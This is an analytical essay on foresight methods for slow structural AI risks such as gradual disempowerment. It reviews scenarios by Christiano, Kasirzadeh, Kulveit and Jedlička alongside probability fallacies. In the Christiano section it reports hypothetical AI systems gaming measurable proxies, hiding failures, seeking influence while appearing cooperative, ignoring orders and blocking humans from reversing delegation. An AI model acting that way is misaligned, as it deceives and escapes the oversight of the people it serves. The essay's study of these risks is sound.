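# Scenario and foresight methods for slow-moving structural AI risks

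## Risks that build up without a single event

Scenario and foresight methods are organised ways of thinking about possible futures. Military planners and oil companies developed them during the Cold War, and governments, companies and climate researchers use them today. A newer use is to study structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI), which arise from how AI changes incentives and institutions rather than from a single misuse or malfunction. For example, if the economy comes to need less and less human work, and the state depends less and less on taxing that work, people might lose influence over both.

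Attacks and accidents are easier to study than a gradual loss of influence because they have a date and a place, leave a record, and often have someone to blame. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) cite the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. No such catalogue exists for lost influence. Grey and Segerie call risks like this "systemic", meaning that no single actor intends them and many actors share the responsibility.

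Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) drew this distinction early, in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Policy discussion at the time sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last link in a causal chain, either the person who misused the system or the system that behaved in unintended ways. Their example from outside AI is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to bring on the war and widen it, even though the trains ran as intended. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. The example relies on a counterfactual test of whether the risk would fall if one agent behaved differently. If it would hardly fall, the problem is structural, as with an avalanche, where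 the steepness of the slope explains more than whatever set the snow moving.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), most of whose contributors were at Google DeepMind, uses much the same test to define structural risks. It defines them as harms from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues what its developer intended) or one system's safety controls would have been enough to prevent the harm. The paper sets these risks aside because each tends to need its own approach and often new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. Nobody can test a society the way a developer tests a model before release.

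Accidents and structural risks can overlap. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars and wanted to impress a new chief executive. The causes of this accident were largely structural. "Structural" describes where a cause lies, so a structural cause can still lead to a single event like this one. The hard cases for foresight methods are those in which a structural cause never produces such an event.

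The most discussed of these risks is gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues contrast it with an abrupt takeover by AI systems. They argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people, and that AI could remove that need. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes how humanity as a whole can lose control gradually as local delegations accumulate, many of them rational for whoever delegates.

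None of this has been shown to be happening now. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools made for AI agents, describes the structural risks of such agents as "mostly theoretical". The worry may be unfounded or just early. To tell which, we would need to know what the risks would look like once they had arrived, and that is hard to know.

### Why they are hard to study

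No single event marks when a society becomes disempowered. A plane crash leads to an inquiry because everyone agrees that it happened, but a slow loss of influence prompts no inquiry. Researchers also have no "before" and "after" to compare.

There is also no agreed threshold for human disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers, as shorthand, a scale of effective human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong human influence). The scale is hard to apply because someone must first decide which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, and a single number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people. Humans could be numerous and rich and still be near 0. The paper counts disempowerment as *permanent* only if there is also no realistic way to restore human influence. An observer checking that condition in 2045 would need to know what people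 could still achieve in 2060.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that might help, such as AI's share of national output or the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. They admit that many social systems have no outside reference point to measure against. This gap matters because risk management relies on thresholds. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, describes how thresholds work for event risks. For example, a finding that a system can give substantial help to people planning cyberattacks may cross a threshold and require action. Nobody has set a corresponding threshold for citizens having too little say. The same document places forecasting AI's effects on society among the most central goals of risk assessment and calls it very challenging.

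The harm comes from many separate decisions, each of which helps someone and is too small to move any national figure. A firm hands its purchasing to an AI system and its prices fall. A ministry automates benefit claims and answers them in a day. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not, so even a manager who worries about the overall trend has reason to follow it. An official who judges each delegation separately will find a benefit every time and may approve them all.

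Scenarios for slow-moving AI risks look decades ahead, so analysts get little feedback to learn from. A weather forecaster can check a forecast the next day and improve, but an analyst who writes in 2026 about 2045 has to wait nineteen years and may have retired by then. The meanings of "job" and "wage" may also have changed, which would make the forecast harder to check.

The last difficulty is reflexivity, which means that a forecast can change the behaviour it is about. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the textbook case from sociology, the bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is a gentler example from technology. It became a shared roadmap for the chip industry, and *Artificial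 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast can also defeat itself. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets (where people trade on the outcomes of elections and other events), describes how supporters of the favourite may stay at home because victory looks certain, or the visible odds may rouse the other side.

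A hypothetical example shows how much publishing a forecast can change the probability of what it predicts. Suppose an outcome has a 40 percent chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and every ten points of published probability provoke enough resistance to lower that chance by five points. Publishing a forecast of 40 percent then lowers the chance to 20 percent. The only forecast that stays accurate once published is about 27 percent, the solution of p = 0.4 − 0.5p. If people instead react by giving up, so that every ten published points add five, the equation becomes p = 0.4 + 0.5p and the accurate forecast is 80 percent. The two cases differ only in how people respond to the forecast.

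Both responses are plausible for AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in a skill once they think machines will take it over, which speeds up the change. Voters and unions who read the same forecast might organise against it. *Price as Focal Point* argues that feedback is strongest when the people who see a signal also decide the outcome, as traders do in financial markets. This condition fits disempowerment well, because the people who read about it are also the people whose actions would cause or prevent it.

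### Why past frequencies do not help much

If an event has a steady yearly probability q, the chance of at least one occurrence in n years is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, gives the example of a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, which adds up to about 63 percent over a century. The formula requires an event that either happens or does not in any given year, and an estimate of q, which usually comes from counting earlier cases. A gradual process has no such event, and it also lacks what forecasters call a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to count. Convergence Analysis says that existential risk from AI in general lacks a reference class too, because there are no records of how often humanity has safely come through the arrival of transformative AI.

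Earlier waves of automation are the obvious substitute for direct evidence. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that labour's share of US national output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. A sceptic can fairly take this as evidence of resilience, since that century included the tractor and the computer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, whereas AI might take over nearly all cognitive work. If they are right, the data include no example of the condition that worries them; otherwise, the data are about the best evidence available. More data on labour's share will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what causes that share to hold steady or fall.

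This is deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know or cannot agree on the causal model, the probabilities or the values at stake. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute RAND, gives a definition with the same elements. A life insurer faces ordinary uncertainty. It cannot know who will die this year, but it has mortality tables and a settled view of what counts as a loss. With gradual disempowerment, people disagree about whether a state funded by AI profits will neglect its citizens, how likely such a state is, and whether a comfortable life without influence would be a loss.

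Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that predictions made under deep uncertainty can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. He and others at RAND developed an alternative, robust decision making, which tests policies across many possible futures to find those that perform acceptably in most of them. Some things are still known under deep uncertainty, including the labour share and a good deal about how states have behaved when they did not need their citizens' taxes.

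### An invented country

The following example describes a fictional democracy in 2045 using four factors, each with two possible states. All figures are invented.

| Factor | One state | The other state |
|---|---|---|
| Work | mostly human | mostly AI |
| Public revenue | from wages | from AI profits |
| Citizens' leverage over government | strong | weak |
| Opposition | organised | dispersed |

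Two states for each of four factors make sixteen combinations. An end state is the imagined later condition of society that a scenario leads to, and the disempowered end state here is AI work, AI-profit revenue and weak leverage. It leaves opposition open, so two of the sixteen combinations fit it. They are rather different places to live in. With an organised opposition, people might still win their influence back. With a dispersed one they might not, and that comes close to the condition about restoring influence in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*

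Opposition is on the list because Jedlička objects that prominent gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so society declines without meaningful resistance. Analysts can use a model to examine whether resistance would succeed only if the model includes opposition as a factor.

The example keeps revenue and leverage separate so that a method can examine the link between them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) comes close to treating them as one factor. It compares a government that lives on taxes from AI capital with rentier states, which live on oil and similar rents, and argues that both lose their incentive to look after citizens. The comparison is useful, but the paper overreaches when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject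 poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia, where many people live well but have little say over their government. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so the link from revenue to leverage is a hypothesis.

The factors are crude. They use the words "mostly" and "weak" without stating thresholds, which nobody has agreed on. But they are simple enough that anyone can think about the whole country at once.

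### Four ways to talk about 2045

A scenario describes one possible future and how it comes about, usually without giving a probability. For the invented country, it might describe how firms replaced their clerks in the 2030s, how the treasury came to depend on a tax on AI companies, and how parliament then stopped listening to voters. Convergence Analysis also uses the word for any combination of factors set to particular values. By that definition, the table already contains sixteen scenarios, but none of them explains how the country got there.

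A forecast assigns a probability to a stated outcome by a stated date, such as a 30 percent chance that taxes on AI profits will exceed taxes on wages in the finance ministry's 2045 accounts. A projection carries a trend or a model forward under stated assumptions. For example, if taxes on wages supplied 60 percent of revenue in 2025 and the share falls by one percentage point a year, it will be 40 percent in 2045. This result follows from the assumptions, however unlikely they are. A vision is a future that somebody wants, such as one in a party programme where machines do the work and citizens vote on how to spend the proceeds.

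Projections, forecasts and scenarios are easily confused in practice. A newspaper can omit a projection's conditions and report it as a forecast, and a reader can infer from a vivid scenario a probability that its author never gave.

Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at RAND, introduced the scenario as a planning tool in the 1950s, taking the word from film and theatre. He wanted to think through how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, a subject with no past frequencies to draw on, so he wrote out sequences of moves and asked at each step what could follow. Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, brought the method into business in the early 1970s. His group described futures in which the oil-producing countries held back supply and the price jumped, as it did in 1973. The episode made scenario planning famous, but it is weaker evidence for the method than its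 fame suggests, because a company that writes several different futures has a fair chance that one of them will resemble what happens. Wack cared more about changing how Shell's managers saw their business than about predicting the right future.

The nuclear war in Kahn's scenarios did not happen and the oil shock in Wack's did, but neither outcome shows whether the reasoning was good. A story in which the invented country comes to rely on AI for work and on AI profits for revenue, while its citizens lose leverage, could be detailed and consistent but still wrong. It could also be right but useless to government. What must a method add to make such a story more credible or a better guide to action?

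## What written scenarios of gradual disempowerment claim and leave out

Several authors have already written scenarios of gradual disempowerment, and reading them closely shows what a method would need to add. Narrative analysis treats a scenario as a chain of claims. The analyst notes where the scenario starts, which steps follow, who acts, when recovery becomes impossible and how the story ends, then asks what supports each step. All three accounts below describe how people could lose control without a sudden takeover, but they differ on the cause and on whether the loss ends in a visible disaster.

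### Three accounts

The earliest scenario is a 2019 blog post, *What failure looks like*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It imagines a world that uses AI fairly widely but has not solved intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its users want. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it does best at goals that someone can measure quickly. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes it prevents. In his story, such measures work well at first, but as the systems improve, they find ways to improve the numbers without achieving the goals behind them. In policing, this ends with failures hidden and complaints suppressed. For a while, people notice and fix the measures. Then the fixing becomes too complex for human reasoning, so people automate that too, and the automated fixes also aim at whatever is easy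 to measure.

Christiano doubted that there would be any moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and educated observers could reasonably disagree. But the second half of his post does describe a point of no return. Some AI systems seek influence and behave well as long as that helps them gain it, while society comes to depend on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. A war or a natural disaster then starts the failures. He also sketched a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find it ignored. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he tied the point of no return to delegation. Once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way of getting it done, and the AI workers could stop them from going back.

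Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She illustrates the accumulative kind with a "perfect storm" set in 2040, which she calls MISTER after its ingredients: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent own over 70 percent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and disinformation hampers attempts to restore order. Governments busy with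 their own crises cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but most of what it disrupted recovered, so it does little to show that they are irreversible. Her scenario also ends in an event with a clear date, so it describes a slow cause with a sudden effect, as in the Uber crash but on a far larger scale.

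*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper presented at a machine learning conference in July 2025, describes a scenario that requires neither a triggering event nor badly behaved AI systems. AI outcompetes people in almost every role, including art and companionship, so institutions no longer need them. Decision-makers at all levels come under pressure to use fewer people. Wealth moves to companies that use AI, which spend some of it on influencing politics and opinion. Human influence declines in the economy, culture and the state together, so people cannot easily use one to repair another. The loss becomes permanent and worldwide, and because human life needs a large share of the world's resources, it might end in extinction.

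The accounts differ on whether better alignment would help. Christiano presents his two problems as the ones that matter most if intent alignment fails. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if systems are aligned this way, because people would hand over power voluntarily. One objection is that people with capable and obedient AI advisers could ask them how to keep control. Some surely would, but the result would depend on whether they took advice that cost them money now and whether enough others did the same.

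### Coding a causal chain

An analyst can examine a story by coding each step as "observed", "argued" or "assumed". "Observed" means that the text contains evidence that the step has happened. "Argued" means that the text contains a reason to expect it. "Assumed" means that the story depends on the step but the text contains neither evidence nor a reason. The analyst also lists who could object at each step and what part they play in the story. The table does this for the chain from the economy to the state that Kulveit and colleagues describe in the lay summary of their conference paper.

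| Step | Code | Who could object | Their part in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outcompetes people in almost every role | Assumed | Workers, professional bodies | None |
| Firms and agencies replace people | Argued: those who resist lose out to those who do not | Workers, managers, customers who prefer people | They resist and lose their place |
| The state lives mainly on taxes on AI profits | Assumed | AI companies, as taxpayers | None |
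| The state has little reason to secure citizens' representation | Argued: it no longer needs their labour | Voters, courts, opposition parties | They struggle to coordinate, because AI gives the state more influence over culture and behaviour |
| Companies turn wealth into political influence, and influence into more wealth | Argued: they profit from replacing people | Regulators, the press, cultural groups | They may defend human work, but companies push them to accept its replacement |
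| The loss becomes permanent and worldwide | Permanence argued, worldwide spread assumed | Countries that kept people in charge | None |

Two people should code the steps separately and discuss the rows on which they differ, because coding involves judgement. One reader might code the first step as "argued", for example, because Kulveit and colleagues explain elsewhere why AI differs from the tractor. But no row can be coded "observed" as written. Corporate lobbying and some replacement of workers are common today, but no state gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, and the last three steps describe what would happen after that.

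The written scenarios contradict each other in the third row. In Kasirzadeh's 2040, a universal basic income falls short partly because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. In the chain from Kulveit and colleagues, the state collects its tax on AI profits and neglects its citizens anyway. These outcomes call for different precautions. A government worried about the first would secure its power to tax AI companies soon, while one worried about the second would also need to give citizens some control over how it spends the money.

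Coding also reveals actors who are missing from the chain. Most owners of AI companies, for example, are people. If they keep control of their companies, a few people end up with great power, which is alarming but is not the disempowerment of humanity. A scenario therefore has to explain how the owners lose their influence. Christiano suggests that investors might still own profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money changes the world. He offers this as a possibility, so it would count as "argued" at best.

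The last step of the analysis is to look for missing feedback. Reinforcing feedback amplifies a change, as when a company uses its wealth to buy policies that make it wealthier. Balancing feedback counteracts a change. When firms dismiss workers, for example, those workers buy less and may vote for a party that taxes machines. For each row, the analyst asks what would counteract the change and whether the text mentions it. Diagrams with signed arrows can record the answers. In the invented country, the chain changes work, then revenue, then leverage, and it allows for an organised opposition only if that opposition loses.

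### Jedlička's objections

Jedlička's critique, published in August 2026, concentrates on Kasirzadeh and on Kulveit and colleagues. He grants that they brought the economy, politics and culture into a debate that had mostly been about machines. But he argues that they stopped too soon, mainly because they include only feedback that reinforces the decline and no meaningful opposition. He attributes this partly to systems analysis, which studies how parts of a society affect one another and is weaker on conflict between groups that want different things.

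Jedlička also calls the scenarios technologically deterministic. The strong form of this view holds that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. A weaker form accepts that society also influences technology, but holds that technology has more influence. Jedlička finds the view somewhat useful, since limits on energy or hardware apply whatever people believe. But he prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

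Jedlička proposes several social mechanisms that could divert, stop or reverse a slide into disempowerment. The first is interpretation. People respond to what they think AI is doing to them, so layoffs that the public blames on AI can have political effects even if bad management caused them. Shared interpretations can lead to mobilisation, which can lead to countermobilisation. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and profits depend on the technology, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or autonomy. His precedents include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the 2023 strike in which Hollywood screenwriters demanded protection from AI. He adds that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

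Institutions can also keep a society committed to an early choice or lead neighbouring societies to develop differently. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, a choice that is expensive to reverse once the tracks are built. Jedlička expects early decisions about training data, open release and safety rules to have similarly lasting effects on later AI systems. He also expects regions to diverge. The European Union's worker protections might reduce the harm from job losses, China's ruling party can control both deployment and public debate, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures.

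His last mechanisms come from social psychology and have opposite effects. Some people may become attached to AI systems and defend them. He cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Others may show reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. An AI carer or tutor that feels controlling may turn its users against AI in general.

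Together these mechanisms lead to Jedlička's idea of a "social singularity". The technological singularity is a supposed threshold after which AI progress becomes explosive. A social singularity is a break in how society behaves, caused by the expectation that this threshold is near and strong enough to change how developers build AI or how governments control it. Society could therefore change course before the technology reaches the threshold, and might prevent it from ever doing so. An ordinary protest or a delayed law would not count. But like disempowerment, a social singularity is hard to identify because it has no clear threshold. Jedlička gives no measure of how strong the reaction must be, so an observer in the middle of one would struggle to tell whether it qualified.

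### The critique against the texts

Jedlička is right about the general tendency of these accounts but overgeneralises, because Kasirzadeh does describe resistance. In her analysis, governments extend surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democracy. Nobody in her scenario organises successfully before the blackout, and the protests and riots that follow it add to the disorder.

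Kasirzadeh's paper also includes balancing feedback, but only in outline. Her diagram shows accumulating risk as a zigzag line, with dips that represent local recoveries. A footnote mentions a threshold beyond which negative (balancing) feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. She leaves open how to recognise that threshold and suggests computer simulation as a next step. She also does not explain who brings about the recoveries or why they eventually stop.

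Kulveit and colleagues raise this objection themselves, asking whether humans would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and they answer "Not necessarily". They argue that people might use the state and cultural attitudes to protect human work, but companies would have a growing incentive and growing means to change both. Jedlička himself acknowledges that the longer paper touches on revolt, which it predicts an AI-enhanced security apparatus would contain. Kulveit and colleagues do not, however, follow a particular movement through a particular dispute to see whether it would lose.

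The paper treats regulation similarly. It offers proposals for slowing or averting the process, but says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. Regulation is presented as something people should try, while the scenario unfolds as though it had failed. That is reasonable in a warning, but it makes the scenario a poor guide for a government that wants to know what would happen if it did act.

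A preference for human company or human work could also slow disempowerment. Some patients will want a human nurse, and some diners a human waiter, even if a machine is cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues mention cultural attitudes as a defence, but they also list companionship and art among the things that machines will supply more competitively, and they expect companies to try to change those attitudes. Their argument would be stronger with an estimate of how many jobs such preferences could protect, because a country where they protect half of all jobs would have different politics from one where they protect a tenth.

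Jedlička mainly targeted two other accounts, but the same test is useful on Christiano's post. Christiano wrote of "significant populist pushes for reform", which he expected to be badly directed, and of states that really would slow down. He also described people correcting bad measures with some success in the early years, which is balancing feedback that weakens as the systems become harder to understand. Of the three accounts, his gives the most detail on how resistance might fail, although it is the shortest and oldest.

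### Whether competition defeats opposition

Christiano expected states that slowed down to "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". Kulveit and colleagues say much the same about anyone who resists the pressure to use fewer people. This is the best reply to Jedlička because it does not assume that the public is passive. Most people in a country could object, organise and win an election, and their country could still lose ground to a rival whose people had done none of this.

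How much ground a cautious country loses depends on how much faster an economy grows when people don't slow it down, and neither text gives a figure. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one restricts AI and grows by 2 percent a year while the other grows by 5 percent. After twenty years the cautious country's economy has grown by almost half and is 56 percent as large as its rival's. Many countries live safely beside a neighbour twice their size, so the argument from competition is weak in this case. It is much stronger if the rival grows by 10 percent a year, because the proportion then falls to 22 percent and the cautious country may have trouble defending itself.

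The reply also depends on somebody refusing to hold back. If Europe, China and the United States adopt AI differently, as Jedlička suggests, a uniform slide into disempowerment is less likely, but at least one of them is also more likely to press ahead and put pressure on the others. An agreement among the main rivals would remove much of that pressure, but Jedlička doubts that they will converge on common rules.

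Jedlička's historical cases show that resistance is common, but not that it works. He acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived. The screenwriters did better, winning contractual limits on the studios' use of AI, but the studios still needed writers at the time. He also accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. He says he has not turned his mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios. His critique is therefore a strong argument against a smooth path to disempowerment, but a much weaker one against disempowerment as an end state.

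The outcome may depend on when people resist. Suppose the clerks' union in the invented country strikes nationwide in 2030, while most work is still human. Offices close, tax receipts fall, and the government has to negotiate. If the same union strikes in 2044, after AI systems have taken over most of the work and most revenue comes from AI profits, hardly anything stops. The clerks can still vote, but their strike no longer gives the government a reason to negotiate. A scenario with organised opposition therefore has to include when the opposition organises and how much the economy still depends on its members at that point.

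## Plausible stories and probable futures

A scenario of the invented country seems more plausible if it explains when the clerks' union strikes and why the strike fails. These details also make it less likely to come true, because a failed strike in 2044 is only one of the ways things could go. Scenario writers mostly aim for plausibility, but a government that has to divide its budget among several dangers also needs some idea of how likely each one is.

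### What "plausible" means

Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, noted that people who work in foresight often use "possible", "plausible" and "probable" interchangeably. An outcome is possible if nothing we know rules it out. For example, voters in the invented country could ban all AI in 2031. A scenario is consistent if its parts do not contradict one another. Consistency is a weak test, because even a story in which AI replaces every worker within days and the tax office adjusts a day later can be consistent.

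Plausibility is more demanding than possibility. Scenario scholars generally call a future plausible if it could happen, is coherent and seems credible to the scenario's users. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013) consider a scenario plausible enough when there is sufficient evidence to call it "occurrable". They developed a set of indications for judging this and illustrated them with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. Urueña (2019) points out in *Understanding "plausibility"* that the field has not settled on one meaning. He distinguishes two uses of the concept, which are to limit the scenarios that planners accept and to help them anticipate futures they would otherwise miss.

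A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that must obey certain rules. Under the conjunction rule, for example, the probability of A and B together can't exceed the probability of A alone. Plausibility has no such rule, and the clerks' union and the finance ministry may find different stories plausible without either making a mathematical error.

Readers may not distinguish plausible futures from probable ones. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 264 graduates saw diagrams of the forces behind British house prices and COVID-19 deaths. Each person was then asked for a high and a low future value that would be "probable", "plausible" or "surprising", and saw only one of those words. For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was £66,000 to £85,000 for "probable",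 £83,000 to £100,000 for "plausible" and £174,000 to £213,000 for "surprising", depending on the complexity of the diagram. A one-sided test found a small difference between "probable" and "plausible" for house prices but none for deaths. The participants were not experts in either subject, and professional planners might separate the words better, but a planner who asks for "plausible" extremes may get a range little wider than the "probable" one.

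Derbyshire and colleagues attribute this to people judging plausibility largely by comparison with past events. Gradual disempowerment, the quiet loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, has no clear precedent. Kasirzadeh's blackout, market crash and riots all resemble past events, so readers may find them more plausible than gradual disempowerment, whatever the actual odds.

Some advice to scenario writers strengthens this pull towards the familiar. In the Brookings Institution paper *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) recommended a "minimal rewrite of the future" and advised against assuming, among other things, machine learning methods that did not yet exist. They wanted to keep planners away from fantasy, but following the rule strictly in 2020 would have excluded much of what AI systems do in 2026.

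### The conjunction fallacy

People often break the conjunction rule when a detail makes a story more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. To see whether professionals make it too, they tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

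One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would completely suspend relations in the same year. Both groups used a nine-point scale from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. The second estimate should have been lower because it required the invasion as well as the suspension, but it was more than three times as high.

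A question about oil produced a smaller gap. The forecasters gave a probability of 0.22 percent to a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36 percent to the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that a large fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise, so mentioning one adds less to their estimate.

Because the groups were separate, nobody in Istanbul knowingly rated an invasion and a break in relations together as more likely than the break alone. The invasion story may have pushed its readers' estimates too high, or forecasters who saw the bare question may have guessed too low because they could not think of anything that would make the superpowers break off relations. The data do not show which happened, and Tversky and Kahneman allow for errors in both directions. In the first case scenarios mislead their readers,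 but in the second they help by supplying a cause that readers had overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but potentially very misleading as the main tool for judging how likely it is.

The wording of a question greatly affects how often people judge part of a group to be larger than the whole. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave the narrower group the higher figure. When the researchers asked instead how many of 100 surveyed men fit each description, 25 percent of students made this mistake. The rate fell to 11 percent among students who also estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55.

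The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with his approach but not with his wish to discredit the original findings. Whoever is right, an analyst working on scenarios can ask a panel to imagine 100 countries like the invented one, then ask in how many the government lives on AI profits by 2045, and in how many of those a clerks' strike has also failed. It's hard to give a higher number for the second question.

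Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the Istanbul result to futurists in *Burdensome Details* (2007). He worried that readers of a detailed future history would accept a set of unsupported claims because a few central ones sounded strong. Knowing about the conjunction fallacy protects readers only to a limited extent. People can correct themselves when they see the long and short versions side by side, but a published scenario seldom includes a shorter one.

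### One long story, or many short routes

Suppose a story about the invented country has six steps. AI systems become good at clerical work, firms replace their clerks, and wage tax revenue falls. The treasury then turns to a tax on AI profits, ministers stop negotiating with the unions, and voters lose control of parliament. Each step has an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent, so it will probably not come true even though every step is likely. If its author adds a failed strike, also with an 80 percent chance, the figure drops to 21 percent.

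Suppose the same end state could come about by five independent routes, each with a 5 percent chance. For instance, parliament might grant emergency powers to an automated administration during a war, or a foreign company might come to run most public services. The chance that none of the five happens is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 23 percent.

The six likely steps and the five unlikely routes therefore give almost the same probability, but they don't feel equally convincing. Tversky and Kahneman warned that when people judge by scenarios, an outcome that would follow from a series of likely steps seems more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. Gradual disempowerment may well be the second kind of outcome, since Kulveit and colleagues expect human influence to come under pressure in the economy, culture and the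 state at once.

Adding detail to a story makes it less probable, but the same end state may be reached by many routes, and each one adds to its probability. Arguments about AI risk often confuse the probability of the story with that of the end state. Someone describes a specific disaster, and a sceptic finds the step at which people would surely have intervened and concludes that there is no danger. But the objection rules out only one route. Optimists have a similar problem, because it is just as easy to find fault with a specific happy future. It would be more useful to ask how likely people are to keep their influence across all possible futures, though this is harder to argue about than a single story.

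The 23 percent figure also depends on the routes being independent, and they rarely are. All five might require AI that can do most office work cheaply. Suppose such AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, and each route has an independent 50 percent chance if it arrives and no chance if it doesn't. Each route still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or just under 10 percent. With each route at 5 percent, the chance of at least one could be as low as 5 percent, if the routes always occurred together, or as high as 25 percent, if no two could occur together.

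In this example, a shared cause makes it less likely that anything goes wrong, but it raises the chance that two or more routes occur together from about 2 percent to about 8 percent. That matters if a country hopes to use one institution to repair another. An analyst should therefore look for what the five routes have in common before combining their probabilities. A common cause may also be easier to monitor than five separate routes.

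### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also make a serious possibility look negligible. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump, who went on to win it, a 2 percent chance, which is roughly the product of six even chances. Yudkowsky criticised this forecast in *The multiple stage fallacy* (2016).

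Yudkowsky's main objection, which Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is that the later probabilities have to be conditional. A forecaster estimating the fifth stage should imagine that the candidate has already survived four and change his view of the candidate accordingly. Arbital's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver's figures gave Trump only a 25 percent chance (0.5 × 0.5) of passing the last two stages, even after he had passed the first four. The entry concedes that a low forecast might still have been reasonable in 2015, since the nomination surprised many people.

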